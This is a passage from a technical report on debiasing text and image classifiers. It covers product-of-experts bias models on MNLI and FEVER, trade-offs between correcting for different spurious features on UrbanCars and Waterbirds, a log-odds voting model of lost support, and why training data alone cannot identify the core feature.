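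The table shows the main model's accuracy on each challenge set, in percent, averaged over three runs. The simple classifier is a small neural network for FEVER and logistic regression for MNLI. The BERT models are listed from smallest to largest.

| Bias model | Claim only (FEVER) | Evidence only (FEVER) | All hypothesis words in premise (MNLI) | Hypothesis a subsequence of premise (MNLI) | Negation in hypothesis (MNLI) |
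|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 88.1 | 28.6 | 14.4 | 77.2 |
| Simple classifier | 87.8 | 94.2 | 38.9 | 26.5 | 77.7 |
| BERT-tiny | 86.9 | 96.0 | 45.3 | 29.5 | 77.1 |
| BERT-mini | 86.8 | 95.0 | 43.0 | 33.8 | 75.2 |
| BERT-small | 87.7 | 94.4 | 40.7 | 30.7 | 73.3 |
| BERT-medium | 87.2 | 94.4 | 36.8 | 27.1 | 72.4 |
| BERT-base | 89.8 | 93.9 | 37.8 | 29.9 | 60.8 |

The best size for the bias model differs by feature. BERT-base is the best bias model for claims and by far the worst for negation. Smaller differences are doubtful. For the feature "all hypothesis words in premise", BERT-tiny leads BERT-mini by 2.2 points, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 3.8 points.

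Without any correction, the main model already gets 77% of the negation challenge set right, compared with 29% and 14% on the two overlap sets. BERT evidently relies much less on negation than on overlap, even though both features predict the label in the training data, so a negation bias model has little to fix. The best one raises accuracy by half a point, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the larger ones lower it. Using BERT-base as the bias model lowers accuracy by 16 points, presumably because it learns to solve many of the negation examples properly, and fusion then makes the main model less likely to do the same.

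Earlier work by He and colleagues had a similar problem with a bias model that ignores word order. On test sets with added negation or reduced overlap, debiasing improved results for entailment but worsened them for the other two labels in two of the main models they tried.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) varied the size of the bias model in *Learning from others' mistakes*, before Zhao and colleagues did so in a study they describe as the first on the subject. The earlier bias model was a small BERT with 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters, trained on all of MNLI without targeting any particular bias feature. As the bias model grew, the main model's accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS rose, eventually to 97%, but by then the main model scored 3% on the entailment half and 28% on MNLI. It had learned to reject entailment almost everywhere, so the 97% is not evidence that it understood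 the sentences.

According to Sanh and colleagues, this happens because a larger bias model confidently predicts the correct label for more examples, so fewer examples contribute to the main model's gradient. The collapse did not occur when Zhao and colleagues used BERT-base as an overlap bias model, and accuracy on MNLI stayed at 82.7%. They trained their bias models only on examples with the relevant feature, which may have limited the damage.

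### Results with the selected bias models combined

Zhao and colleagues then combined the selected bias models in a joint product and trained one main model for each task. For FEVER, they weighted the bias models but did not report the weights or how they chose them. The table compares the results with those of other methods. Its FEVER-Symmetric results are for the first version of that dataset.

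| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.78 | 63.05 | 86.10 | 58.34 |
| Product of experts, simple bias model | 83.52 | 67.07 | 86.26 | 59.93 |
| Reweighting | 83.89 | 65.10 | 85.20 | 58.86 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.74 | 70.51 | 85.13 | 55.65 |
| Product of experts, selected bias models | 81.46 | 70.58 | 93.33 | 69.08 |

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the selected bias models raise accuracy over ordinary training by 10.7 points on FEVER-Symmetric and by 8.2 points, from 65.26% to 73.46%, on its second version. But accuracy on the ordinary FEVER data also rises by 7 points, which is strange because removing a feature that predicts the label in-distribution should not improve in-distribution predictions. When Sanh and colleagues applied the product of experts to FEVER, ordinary accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.0%. Zhao and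 colleagues do not explain the gain on ordinary data, and something other than the removal of bias may have contributed to the gains on both the ordinary and symmetric data.

On HANS, the selected bias models beat ordinary training by 7.5 points but only tie with confidence regularisation, which is 3.3 points better on MNLI.

### The negation bias model and HANS

Zhao and colleagues used HANS, which contains no hypotheses with negation words, to test the effect of a bias model that targets a feature absent from the test data. They fused a BERT-tiny negation model with the main model, but only on training examples with a negation word. Accuracy on HANS fell from 63.05% to 59.93%. Bias models for the two overlap features raised it, to 65.39% for "all hypothesis words in premise" and 63.65% for "hypothesis a subsequence of premise".

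The training data give a well-documented reason to correct for negation, and only someone who knew the test data would have a reason not to. Zhao and colleagues wrote that a negation model "sometimes hurts" accuracy on HANS. They called conflicts between bias features "an unexplored yet very important direction" and left them for future study, although some work on this already existed, since Liu and colleagues had published their seven test sets two years earlier.

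The fall of 3.1 points may only reflect variation between runs, since each figure is an average of three runs and the standard deviation of ordinary training was 3.07 points. Accuracy on HANS is known to vary widely from run to run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classification layer. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS examples whose hypothesis rearranges words from the premise but is not entailed by it ranged from 5% to 55%.

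A test set of 30,000 examples might seem large enough to prevent this. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, show why it is not. Let $c_i$ be 1 if a trained model gets example $i$ right and 0 otherwise. The variance of accuracy $A$ over training runs is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{1}{N^2}\left[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(c_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(c_i, c_j)\right].$$

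Zhou and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.5 points on HANS over ten runs of BERT-base, trained on MNLI and SNLI together. If the examples varied independently, the standard deviation could not exceed 0.3 points. But the examples come from templates, and a model that changes its answer on one sentence pair tends to change it on all the similar ones.

The figures from the 100 runs imply a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 3 points for HANS as a whole. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard error of about 1.6 to 2.4 points. The fall after adding the negation model is 1.3 to 1.9 standard errors, so it could plausibly be due to chance, as could the two smaller gains from the overlap models. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the product of weights scored 9.2 points below the uncorrected model on HANS, which is hard to attribute to chance even with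 three runs.

There are other reasons for caution about the negation result. The combined model that reached 70.58% included a negation bias model, so any harm that model did was not enough to cancel the benefit of the others. Zhao and colleagues did not train the combination without it, so their results don't show whether it helped or hurt there. It can't be worked out from the single-bias results either, because the effects don't add up. Separately, the three bias models changed accuracy on HANS by +2.3, +0.6 and −3.1 points, a total of −0.2, while the combination gained 7.5.

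The selection procedure would favour logistic regression over BERT-tiny, the harmful negation model, because BERT-tiny scored no better than ordinary training on the negation challenge set. On these figures, leaving out the BERT-tiny model would not lower accuracy on test data with negation and might raise it on HANS. The choice is harder when a correction clearly helps on one kind of test data and hurts on another, as the overlap correction does in Liu and colleagues' table.

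### Later experiments

The negation result seems to have no direct replication, but researchers have found similar side effects elsewhere. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* studies methods that try to equalise a model's performance across chosen subgroups of the data. Some choices of subgroups gave worse results than no mitigation. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), "bias" means social stereotypes in language models, and reducing one kind, such as gender stereotypes, frequently made another kind worse.

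In *SMoA*, the closest follow-up on natural language inference, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023) used most of the same test sets with RoBERTa-base. They trained the model on MNLI and then on examples that contradict one bias feature, instead of fusing bias models. Training on HANS-style examples raised accuracy on HANS from 71.5% to 87.3% but lowered it on SNLI-hard from 75.9% to 72.7%. Training on examples that contradict hypothesis clues raised accuracy on the hypothesis-pattern set from 79.5% to 86.0% and on HANS to 74.7%, but lowered it on a group of stress tests from 72.4% to 67.4%. Conflict between bias features therefore also occurs with methods other than product of experts and reweighting.

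In both of these studies, correcting for overlap lowers accuracy on tests for hypothesis clues, while correcting for hypothesis clues does not lower accuracy on HANS. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found the opposite. Their hypothesis-only correction slightly lowered accuracy on HANS, and their overlap correction slightly raised it on MNLI-hard. Which correction interferes with the other may therefore depend on the bias models, the test sets or just the training runs, so practitioners cannot assume that two corrections will interact the same way in a new setting.

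The earlier ensemble succeeded, but a majority vote among the three separately trained models scored 77.6% on HANS, almost 10 points below the model trained on HANS-style examples. The score fell because the other two models could outvote that one. A single model trained on all three kinds of examples reached 86.3%.

Liu, Yan and colleagues improved on this with a *mixture of adapters*, small trainable modules inserted into a frozen main model. For each input, a learned gate activates two of the five modules in each layer. Average accuracy on the adversarial test sets rose to 81.4%, compared with 77.9% for the uncorrected model and 80.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixed data. The mixture still scored 2.3 points below the uncorrected model on the stress tests and on MNLI. It also requires training examples that contradict each bias feature, including examples in the style of HANS,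 and must be retrained whenever a new bias feature is discovered.

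## Why removing one bias feature can hurt test examples that contain another

The experiments on language inference show that corrections can interfere with each other, but they are poorly suited to explaining why, because most of their test sets control only one bias feature. With images, researchers can paste several bias features into a picture and choose how often each agrees with the label. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) did this with two features in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* and found that correcting for one often lowered accuracy on images where the other was misleading.

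### UrbanCars

Each image in the UrbanCars dataset shows a car in the centre, a background, and an object to the right of the car. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as vans and pickup trucks. Urban backgrounds are alleys or crosswalks, and country backgrounds are forest or field roads. Urban objects include stop signs and fire hydrants, and country objects include cows and horses.

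In the training data, the background matches the car in 95% of images, and the object independently matches the car in 95%. Both match in 90.25% of images, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 10 of the 4,000 images in each class. In the test data, all combinations are equally common.

Li and colleagues compute in-distribution accuracy by weighting the accuracy on each group of test images by the group's frequency in training. A *gap* is the accuracy on one kind of image minus this in-distribution accuracy. The background gap uses images where only the background doesn't match, the object gap uses images where only the object doesn't match, and the combined gap uses images where neither matches. Li and colleagues introduced the gaps because *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy over all groups, mostly reflects images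 where neither feature matches, so it can fail to show a trade-off between the two features.

The table shows some of their results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Group DRO and subsampling need labels for the bias features. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss, and subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size. Just Train Twice doesn't need these labels for training. It trains a first model for one or two epochs (passes through the data), then trains the main model with extra weight on the images the first model got wrong. CutMix is a general augmentation method that pastes patches of one training image into another.

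| Method | Features labelled in training | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
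| Subsampling | background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | none | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | none | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| CutMix | none | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |

Li and colleagues tested four methods with labels for only one feature at a time. In all eight cases, the gap for the unlabelled feature widened. But accuracy on images where neither feature matches rose in all eight, so a researcher who looked only at those images would have missed the wider gap.

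The large effects of subsampling may also come from the smaller training set. Balancing the groups for one feature reduces it from 8,000 images to about 800, which may leave the model worse at recognising the cars themselves. But Group DRO keeps all the images, and its gap for the unlabelled feature still roughly doubles.

Just Train Twice works much like a bias model, because the first model's errors determine what the main model learns. The gap it widens depends on when the first model stops training. After one epoch of ordinary training, the model's predictions agree with the background on 82.6% of validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures are about 71%. Stopping the first model after one epoch therefore makes the method correct mostly for the background, while training it for a second epoch shifts the correction towards the object.

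Adding another bias model did not solve this. The method Learning from Failure trains one network, the bias model, to exaggerate bias features and another to avoid them. In the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues added a second bias model to see whether the two would pick up different features. The gaps were −15.6, −12.7 and −71.2, slightly worse than with ordinary training.

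### ImageNet-W

Li and colleagues also found a bias feature that nobody had added deliberately. In ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes, many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the centre, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. ImageNet-W is a copy of the validation set with a similar watermark on every image. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.1% on the original validation set to 49.4% on ImageNet-W, but its accuracy on the carton class rises by 40 percentage points.

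Training on images with altered textures reduced the accuracy drop on an existing test of texture reliance from 69.4 to 64.0 points. However, the accuracy gain on the carton class from adding a watermark grew from 30 to 36 points, and the accuracy drop on an existing test of background reliance grew from 5.2 to 5.7 points. These side effects are small. The carton class has only 50 validation images, so a 6-point change is three images. UrbanCars gives much stronger evidence that reducing reliance on one bias can increase reliance on another.

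Li and colleagues proposed an ensemble of last layers as a remedy but left a theoretical explanation to future work. This report discusses the ensemble later, with other methods that choose at test time.

### A model of the effect

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this effect in a simplified setting with two equally common labels, $+1$ and $-1$. Each input has one core feature and several bias features, and each feature points to one of the labels. In the training data, the core feature points to the right label with probability $p$ and bias feature $j$ with probability $\rho_j$, where all these probabilities are above one half. The features are independent given the label.

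Let $v_c$ and $v_j$ be the labels that the features point to. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the label are then a sum with one term per feature:

$$\log\frac{P(+1 \mid x)}{P(-1 \mid x)} = v_c\,\lambda(p) + \sum_j v_j\,\lambda(\rho_j), \qquad \lambda(u) = \log\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

Logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly this sum. The sum works like a vote in which each feature's weight is the log-odds that it predicts the correct label.

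*Coverage* is the set of bias features that a debiasing procedure neutralises. Alavi covers a feature by editing the training inputs, for example by giving each image a random background and keeping its label. The feature then predicts the label correctly half of the time. Since $\lambda(1/2) = 0$, the feature drops out of the sum, and the weights of the other features stay the same.

A *flip group* contains the test examples on which a stated set $F$ of bias features points to the wrong label and the other bias features point to the right one. In Alavi's definition, the core feature is right throughout. If $U$ is the set of uncovered features, the score in favour of the right label is

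$$M(F) = \lambda(p) + \sum_{j \in U,\ j \notin F} \lambda(\rho_j) - \sum_{j \in U \cap F} \lambda(\rho_j),$$

and the classifier is right exactly when this score is positive.

It follows that worst-group accuracy never falls as coverage grows. The lowest score belongs to the group in which every uncovered feature is wrong:

$$\min_F M(F) = \lambda(p) - \sum_{j \in U} \lambda(\rho_j).$$

Covering another feature removes one of the subtracted terms, so the lowest score rises. Once the core weight exceeds the sum of the uncovered weights, the model classifies every group correctly. This can happen before every feature is covered, and covering the features with the largest weights first meets this condition with the fewest features.

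A single flip group can still get worse. If an uncovered feature $j$ points to the right label in that group, it adds $\lambda(\rho_j)$ to the score, and covering it takes this support away. The group changes from right to wrong exactly when

$$0 < M(F) \leq \lambda(\rho_j).$$

Before the correction, feature $j$ helped outweigh a misleading feature. Afterwards, the core feature and any remaining support are too weak to outweigh it.

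### A worked example

Suppose the core feature is right 80% of the time, bias feature 1 is right 90% of the time and bias feature 2 is right 75% of the time. Their weights are $\log 4 = 1.386$, $\log 9 = 2.197$ and $\log 3 = 1.099$. With nothing covered, examples in which only feature 1 is wrong have a score of $1.386 + 1.099 - 2.197 = 0.288$, so the classifier labels them correctly. Covering feature 2 removes 1.099 and leaves $-0.811$, so the classifier labels them incorrectly.

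The table shows the scores of all four flip groups under each choice of coverage.

| Covered | Neither feature wrong | Only feature 1 wrong | Only feature 2 wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.682 | 0.288 | 2.485 | −1.910 |
| Feature 2 | 3.584 | −0.811 | 3.584 | −0.811 |
| Feature 1 | 2.485 | 2.485 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Both | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

Covering feature 1 alone lets the model classify every group correctly, because the core weight of 1.386 exceeds the one remaining bias weight of 1.099. Covering feature 2 alone fixes no group and makes the model misclassify one that it previously got right. The lowest score rises from −1.910 to −0.811 but stays negative, so worst-group accuracy remains zero. The guarantee that the worst group never gets worse therefore doesn't rule out a correction that harms some groups and helps none.

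Choosing by in-distribution accuracy would give the wrong answer here. That accuracy, including inputs where the core feature is wrong, is 91.5% with nothing covered, 90% with feature 2 covered and 80% with feature 1 covered.

When a feature is fully covered, whether it is right no longer affects the score, so the groups "only feature 1 wrong" and "both wrong" have the same score in the second row of the table. UrbanCars shows a similar pattern. Subsampling with object labels gives a background gap of −60.2 and a combined gap of −62.4. With background labels, it gives an object gap of −36.4 and a combined gap of −35.8. Group DRO with background labels has an object gap of −26.9 but a combined gap of −56.5, which suggests that it only partly removed the model's reliance on the background.

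### Lost support and growing reliance

Li and colleagues describe the effect as a correction that amplifies reliance on other features. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also warns that removing known bias features can lead models to exploit others. In the worked example, though, reliance on feature 1 does not grow, since its weight is 2.197 both before and after the correction. The model fails on the group only because feature 2 no longer offsets feature 1.

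Either explanation could produce a wider gap for one feature, but images where neither feature matches the label can sometimes distinguish them. If a correction only weakens one feature's influence, accuracy on these images should not fall, because that feature pointed to the wrong label. CutMix narrowed the object gap on UrbanCars, but the combined gap widened from −69.2 to −86.5, so the model must have come to rely more on the background relative to the car. This doesn't contradict Alavi's theorem, because CutMix does not neutralise a particular feature.

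Alavi also analyses noise-free training data, in which the core feature and all uncovered bias features always indicate the correct class. Gradient descent then approaches the classifier with the largest margin between the two classes. The same voting rule holds, but each feature's vote is weighted by the square of its magnitude in the input. In one simulation, the core feature had magnitude 1 and three bias features had magnitudes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. With the classifier's coefficient vector rescaled to unit length, covering the strongest bias feature raised the coefficient of the 0.8 feature from 0.467 to 0.548 and that of the 0.7 feature from 0.408 to 0.480.

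Because the core feature's coefficient rises by the same factor, this increase leaves the balance between the core and bias features unchanged, although it looks like growing reliance. The model still starts misclassifying the group in which the two weaker bias features are wrong, because the votes for the correct label fall from 1.81 to 1 while the opposing votes remain at 1.13.

Deep networks may behave differently, because they can ignore a feature when stronger ones are enough. *MiMu* (2025), a study of transformers trained on data with several bias features, suggests that a weak bias feature can reduce a model's reliance on a strong one, but describes such interactions as an open question. If a weak feature does have this effect, removing it would increase the model's reliance on the strong one.

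### Tests with four and eight planted features

Alavi tested the theory on small photographs of cats and dogs with four planted bias features: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each feature matched the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 classifier five times for each of the 16 possible choices of coverage and scored every model on all 16 flip groups.

Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy in-distribution and 0% in the worst group. Average worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with one bias feature covered, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. The model had learned to rely more on each bias feature than on the animal, so, as the theory predicts, it classified most examples in every group correctly only when all four features were covered.

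The effect of covering one more feature can be measured in 512 combinations of existing coverage, added feature and flip group. Accuracy changed significantly in 371 of them. In 97.6% of those 371, it changed in the predicted direction, falling if the newly covered feature pointed to the right label and rising if it pointed to the wrong one. When the newly covered feature pointed to the right label and a feature that was still uncovered pointed to the wrong one, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

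The sign test is more lenient than the theorem. It counts any fall as correct if the covered feature had been helpful, but the theorem predicts no change when all the misleading features in a group are already covered. Accuracy in those groups fell by 8.5 points on average, mostly when Alavi covered the last remaining feature. The theorem assumes that the core feature is right throughout the group, but some animals in the photographs are hard to recognise, and helpful bias features had been helping the classifier get those images right. Similarly, if the core feature in the worked example is wrong 20% of the time, covering feature 1 lowers accuracy from 100% to 80% when both bias features are right.

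Reliance on a remaining feature also grew in at least one case. In one of the five runs, the ordinary model barely used the grating, and randomising it changed the difference between the two class scores by only 0.08 on average. After Alavi covered the other three features and retrained the model, randomising the grating changed the difference by 2.97.

Another experiment added four more bias features but covered only the original four. On the 15 flip groups where only the new features are misleading, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of these groups and rose in none. The groups where only the covered features are misleading improved slightly, from 98.0% to 100%, and in-distribution accuracy fell slightly, from 99.9% to 99.2%.

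Treating each feature as a vote accounts for most of the loss. Suppose that the four uncovered features have equal weight and the core feature has almost none. The classifier is then right in the four groups with one misleading feature, wrong in the five groups with three or four, and tied in the six groups with two. If half of the ties go the right way, average accuracy is 7/15, or 46.7%, close to the measured 47.3%. Before the correction, the original four features helped in all 15 groups and could outvote up to three misleading ones.

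### Waterbirds with two bias features

Alavi's most realistic test extends Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Alavi added a second bias feature, a watermark whose presence or absence agrees with the label 90% of the time. The table gives accuracy for a pretrained ResNet-50, averaged over five runs.

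| Covered | Neither misleading | Background misleading | Watermark misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.6 | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | 99.3 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Watermark | 99.2 | 86.2 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 |

Covering the background lowers performance by 3.8 points when only the watermark is misleading, and covering the watermark lowers it by 5.7 points when only the background is misleading. Performance on the worst group improves in both cases. As in the worked example, whether a feature is misleading makes almost no difference once it is covered.

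The theory predicts the direction of these effects but not their size. When Alavi put the average measured influence of each feature into the formula, it predicted that every group would still be classified correctly, because the bird has more influence than both bias features combined. The drops in accuracy come from individual images where the bird is harder to classify than average.

Alavi also measured how much switching a feature changes the difference between the two class scores. Covering the background raised this figure from 2.6 to 3.3 for the watermark, and covering the watermark raised it from 4.4 to 5.0 for the background. Greater reliance on the remaining feature may therefore have contributed to the losses. But the scale of the scores varies between training runs, so small differences in these figures are not reliable.

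A test with CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, comes closer to isolating the effect of lost support. Alavi froze the model and trained only a new last layer. Covering the background reduced the measured reliance on the watermark from 5.6 to 4.9, but accuracy still fell from 96.2% to 89.5% on images where only the watermark is misleading. Because reliance fell, growing reliance is unlikely to explain the loss. When Alavi fine-tuned the whole model instead, covering the background raised reliance on the watermark from 2.6 to 4.0, and accuracy on those images fell from 98.4% to 94.8%.

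### Does this apply to bias-model fusion?

Alavi's theorems are about editing the training inputs, whereas fusion changes the loss. The result carries over to the product of experts under ideal conditions. As described earlier, a main model that fits the training data perfectly learns the true label probabilities divided by those of the bias models. Dividing probabilities means subtracting log-odds. A calibrated bias model for feature 2 has log-odds of $+1.099$ or $-1.099$, which is what feature 2 contributes to the full sum, so the main model is left with the other terms.

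In the worked example, when only feature 1 is wrong, the odds in favour of the right label are $4 \times 3 / 9 = 4/3$. The bias model for feature 2 gives odds of 3. Dividing 4/3 by 3 leaves 4/9, so the main model predicts the wrong label, just as it does after editing.

Both of Alavi's consequences therefore hold for the joint product if the classes are balanced, the features are independent given the label, each bias model is calibrated and uses only its own feature, and the main model learns the resulting function exactly.

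In this two-class setting, reweighting also exactly removes the correlation between feature 2 and the label. Examples where feature 2 agrees with the label get a weight of 0.25, and the others get 0.75. Since the first group is three times as common, feature 2 agrees with the label in half of the weighted data. Debiased focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ squares these weights and overcorrects. Feature 2 then agrees with the label in only a quarter of the weighted data, so the main model learns to predict the opposite of the label that feature 2 indicates.

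Bias models for MNLI do not meet all of these conditions. An underconfident bias model, for example, subtracts too little and so only partly covers the feature. When Alavi simulated partial coverage by editing only half of the training inputs, only 35% of the predicted drops in accuracy occurred, compared with 98% when all were edited. Imperfect fusion might likewise reduce both the harm to other groups and the intended benefit.

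Alavi's experiments on MNLI do not settle whether removing one bias feature hurts examples that contain another. A product of experts with a bias model for the features that HANS targets raised accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 69.8%, but Alavi did not vary which features the bias model covered. In another experiment, a program learned to choose which kinds of rewritten examples to add to the training data, and it began with examples whose hypotheses had been lengthened. Accuracy on HANS first fell to 56.6%, then rose to 62.3% as the program added other kinds. Alavi interprets the fall as a Whac-A-Mole effect. However, lengthening a hypothesis was the kind of rewrite most likely to change the correct label, so mislabeled training examples could have caused the fall.

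The idea that lost support explains the earlier conflicts on MNLI is therefore a conjecture. Lost support could explain why Liu and colleagues' overlap correction lowered accuracy on hypotheses with misleading wording. If overlap favored the right label for some of those examples, the correction would have removed a signal that offset the wording.

This explanation fits less well with the lower HANS score that Zhao and colleagues found after adding a negation bias model. HANS hypotheses contain no negation words, so no such word could have supported the right answer. The absence of negation is weak evidence against contradiction, but losing that evidence should hurt performance only on the half of HANS where entailment is correct. A direct test would be to train a main model with every subset of the bias models, then group the test examples by which label each bias feature points to.

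## Why training data cannot show which bias features to remove

The voting rule predicts which groups of test examples a correction will help or harm, but only for someone who already knows which feature is the core. Training data cannot supply that knowledge on their own. The argument has four steps:

1. A debiasing method that sees only training examples can learn at most the joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ of their inputs and labels. More examples make the estimate of this distribution more precise but add nothing else.
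2. Whether a feature is core depends on how it relates to the label in other distributions, and therefore on the process that produced the data.
3. Two processes can produce the same $P(X, Y)$ even though a different feature is core in each.
4. A method that receives the same data in both cases makes the same choice in both, so it is wrong in at least one. Choosing at random only spreads the errors over both cases.

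### Two processes behind the same data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the third step with coloured images of handwritten digits. Each image shows a 0 or a 1 in red or green and is labelled 0 or 1. Shape predicts the label correctly in 75% of the training images and colour in 85%, and shape and colour are independent given the label.

| | Colour right | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|
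| Shape right | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape wrong | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Two processes produce exactly these frequencies. In both, the images come in equal numbers from two *environments*, which are parts of the data collected under different conditions. The training data do not record which environment each image came from.

- If shape is the core feature, the label follows it 75% of the time everywhere. Colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one environment and 90% in the other.
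- If colour is the core feature, the label follows it 85% of the time everywhere. Shape matches the label in 80% of the images in one environment and 70% in the other.

Now suppose the bias feature matches the label in only 10% of the test images. A classifier that follows shape is right 75% of the time under the first process and 10% under the second. One that follows colour is right 10% of the time under the first process and 85% under the second.

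The numbers are not a special case. Any joint distribution of two features and a label factorises in two ways:

$$P(x_1, x_2, y) = P(x_1)\,P(y \mid x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1, y) = P(x_2)\,P(y \mid x_2)\,P(x_1 \mid x_2, y).$$

In the first version, $P(y \mid x_1)$ may be the stable part while $P(x_2 \mid x_1, y)$ changes from one environment to the next. In the second, $x_1$ and $x_2$ switch roles. With more features, any non-empty set of them can take the place of $x_1$, so three features allow seven answers.

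Lin and colleagues prove a general version. They treat the direct causes of the label as core and assume that the label depends only on these and on independent noise. If the bias features are related to the label in the pooled data, another division into core and bias features always produces the same $P(X, Y)$, and its core set includes at least one true bias feature. Alavi adds that two causal models with the same training distribution can differ on every flip group.

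The table shows the consequence in an experiment with both versions of the digit data, giving test accuracy in percent. *Invariant risk minimisation* looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment, and requires the environments to be known. *Environment inference* estimates them from the predictions of an ordinarily trained model. Learning from Failure, which also appeared in the UrbanCars experiments, uses one biased and one debiased network.

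| Method | Knows the environments | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, core feature only | no | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Environment inference | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Every method that is given all the features but not the environments succeeds on one version and fails on the other. Someone who tested only on the first version might wrongly conclude that environment inference had solved the problem.

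The theorem does not rule out success on a particular dataset, but that success depends on an assumption. According to Lin and colleagues, Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and Sanh and colleagues' small bias model all need a first model that relies heavily on the bias feature. The first model does so when the bias feature is easier to learn than the core feature, which $P(X, Y)$ does not guarantee. Bias models for overlap or negation in MNLI avoid this assumption only because researchers chose those features from their knowledge of the task.

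### Three ways to define the best choice

Knowing the core feature would still not settle which bias features to remove. If the core feature predicts the label imperfectly, bias features add information on some test data and mislead on others. A choice for unknown test data therefore needs a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of test distributions and a rule for comparing performance across them. Let $A_Q(f)$ be the accuracy of classifier $f$ on distribution $Q$. Three common rules are:

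- *Average accuracy*, $\sum_Q w_Q A_Q(f)$, where $w_Q$ is the probability of encountering $Q$. Higher is better.
- *Worst-case accuracy*, $\min_Q A_Q(f)$. This is worst-group accuracy if each group of test examples counts as one distribution. Higher is better.
- *Maximum regret*, $\max_Q \left[\max_{f'} A_Q(f') - A_Q(f)\right]$, the largest shortfall from the classifier that would have been best on the same distribution. Lower is better.

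These rules can favour different corrections. Suppose that in the training data the core feature is right 70% of the time, bias feature 1 80% and bias feature 2 75%, and that the three are independent given the label. Under the voting rule, a model with nothing removed follows the majority of the three features. Removing either bias feature makes the model follow the other, and removing both makes it follow the core feature.

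The table covers three equally likely test distributions. The core feature is still right 70% of the time in each, and the column headings show how often features 1 and 2 are right. All figures are percentages, except regret, which is in percentage points.

| Removed | 95 and 20 | 90 and 30 | 40 and 50 | Average | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9 | 73.2 | 55.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 | **22.1** |
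| Feature 1 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 75.0 |
| Feature 2 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 40.0 | **75.0** | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Both | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | **70.0** | 25.0 |

Removing feature 2 gives the highest average accuracy, removing both features gives the highest worst-case accuracy, and removing nothing gives the lowest regret. The average also depends on the assumed probabilities. If the third distribution had a probability above 43% and the other two were equally likely, removing both features would give the highest average.

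Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, argue for using regret because worst-case error is sensitive to noise. In one example, a learner must pick a single estimate for the means of two distributions, and the loss is the squared error. One distribution always gives 0.1, and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the means are 0.1 and 0.5. The estimate 0.3 is within 0.2 of both means. But the noisy distribution adds 0.25 to the loss of any estimate. As a result, the worst-case loss is 0.29 for the estimate 0.3 and only 0.26 for the estimate 0.6, which favours 0.6. Regret subtracts most of this unavoidable loss and favours 0.3.

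They also give an example against regret. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and another has losses just above 0.5 and 0.4. A third model has losses of 0 and 1, so regret on the first distribution is measured against 0. The first model then has the lowest worst-case regret because its loss on that distribution is slightly lower than the second model's, although the second model is far better on the other distribution.

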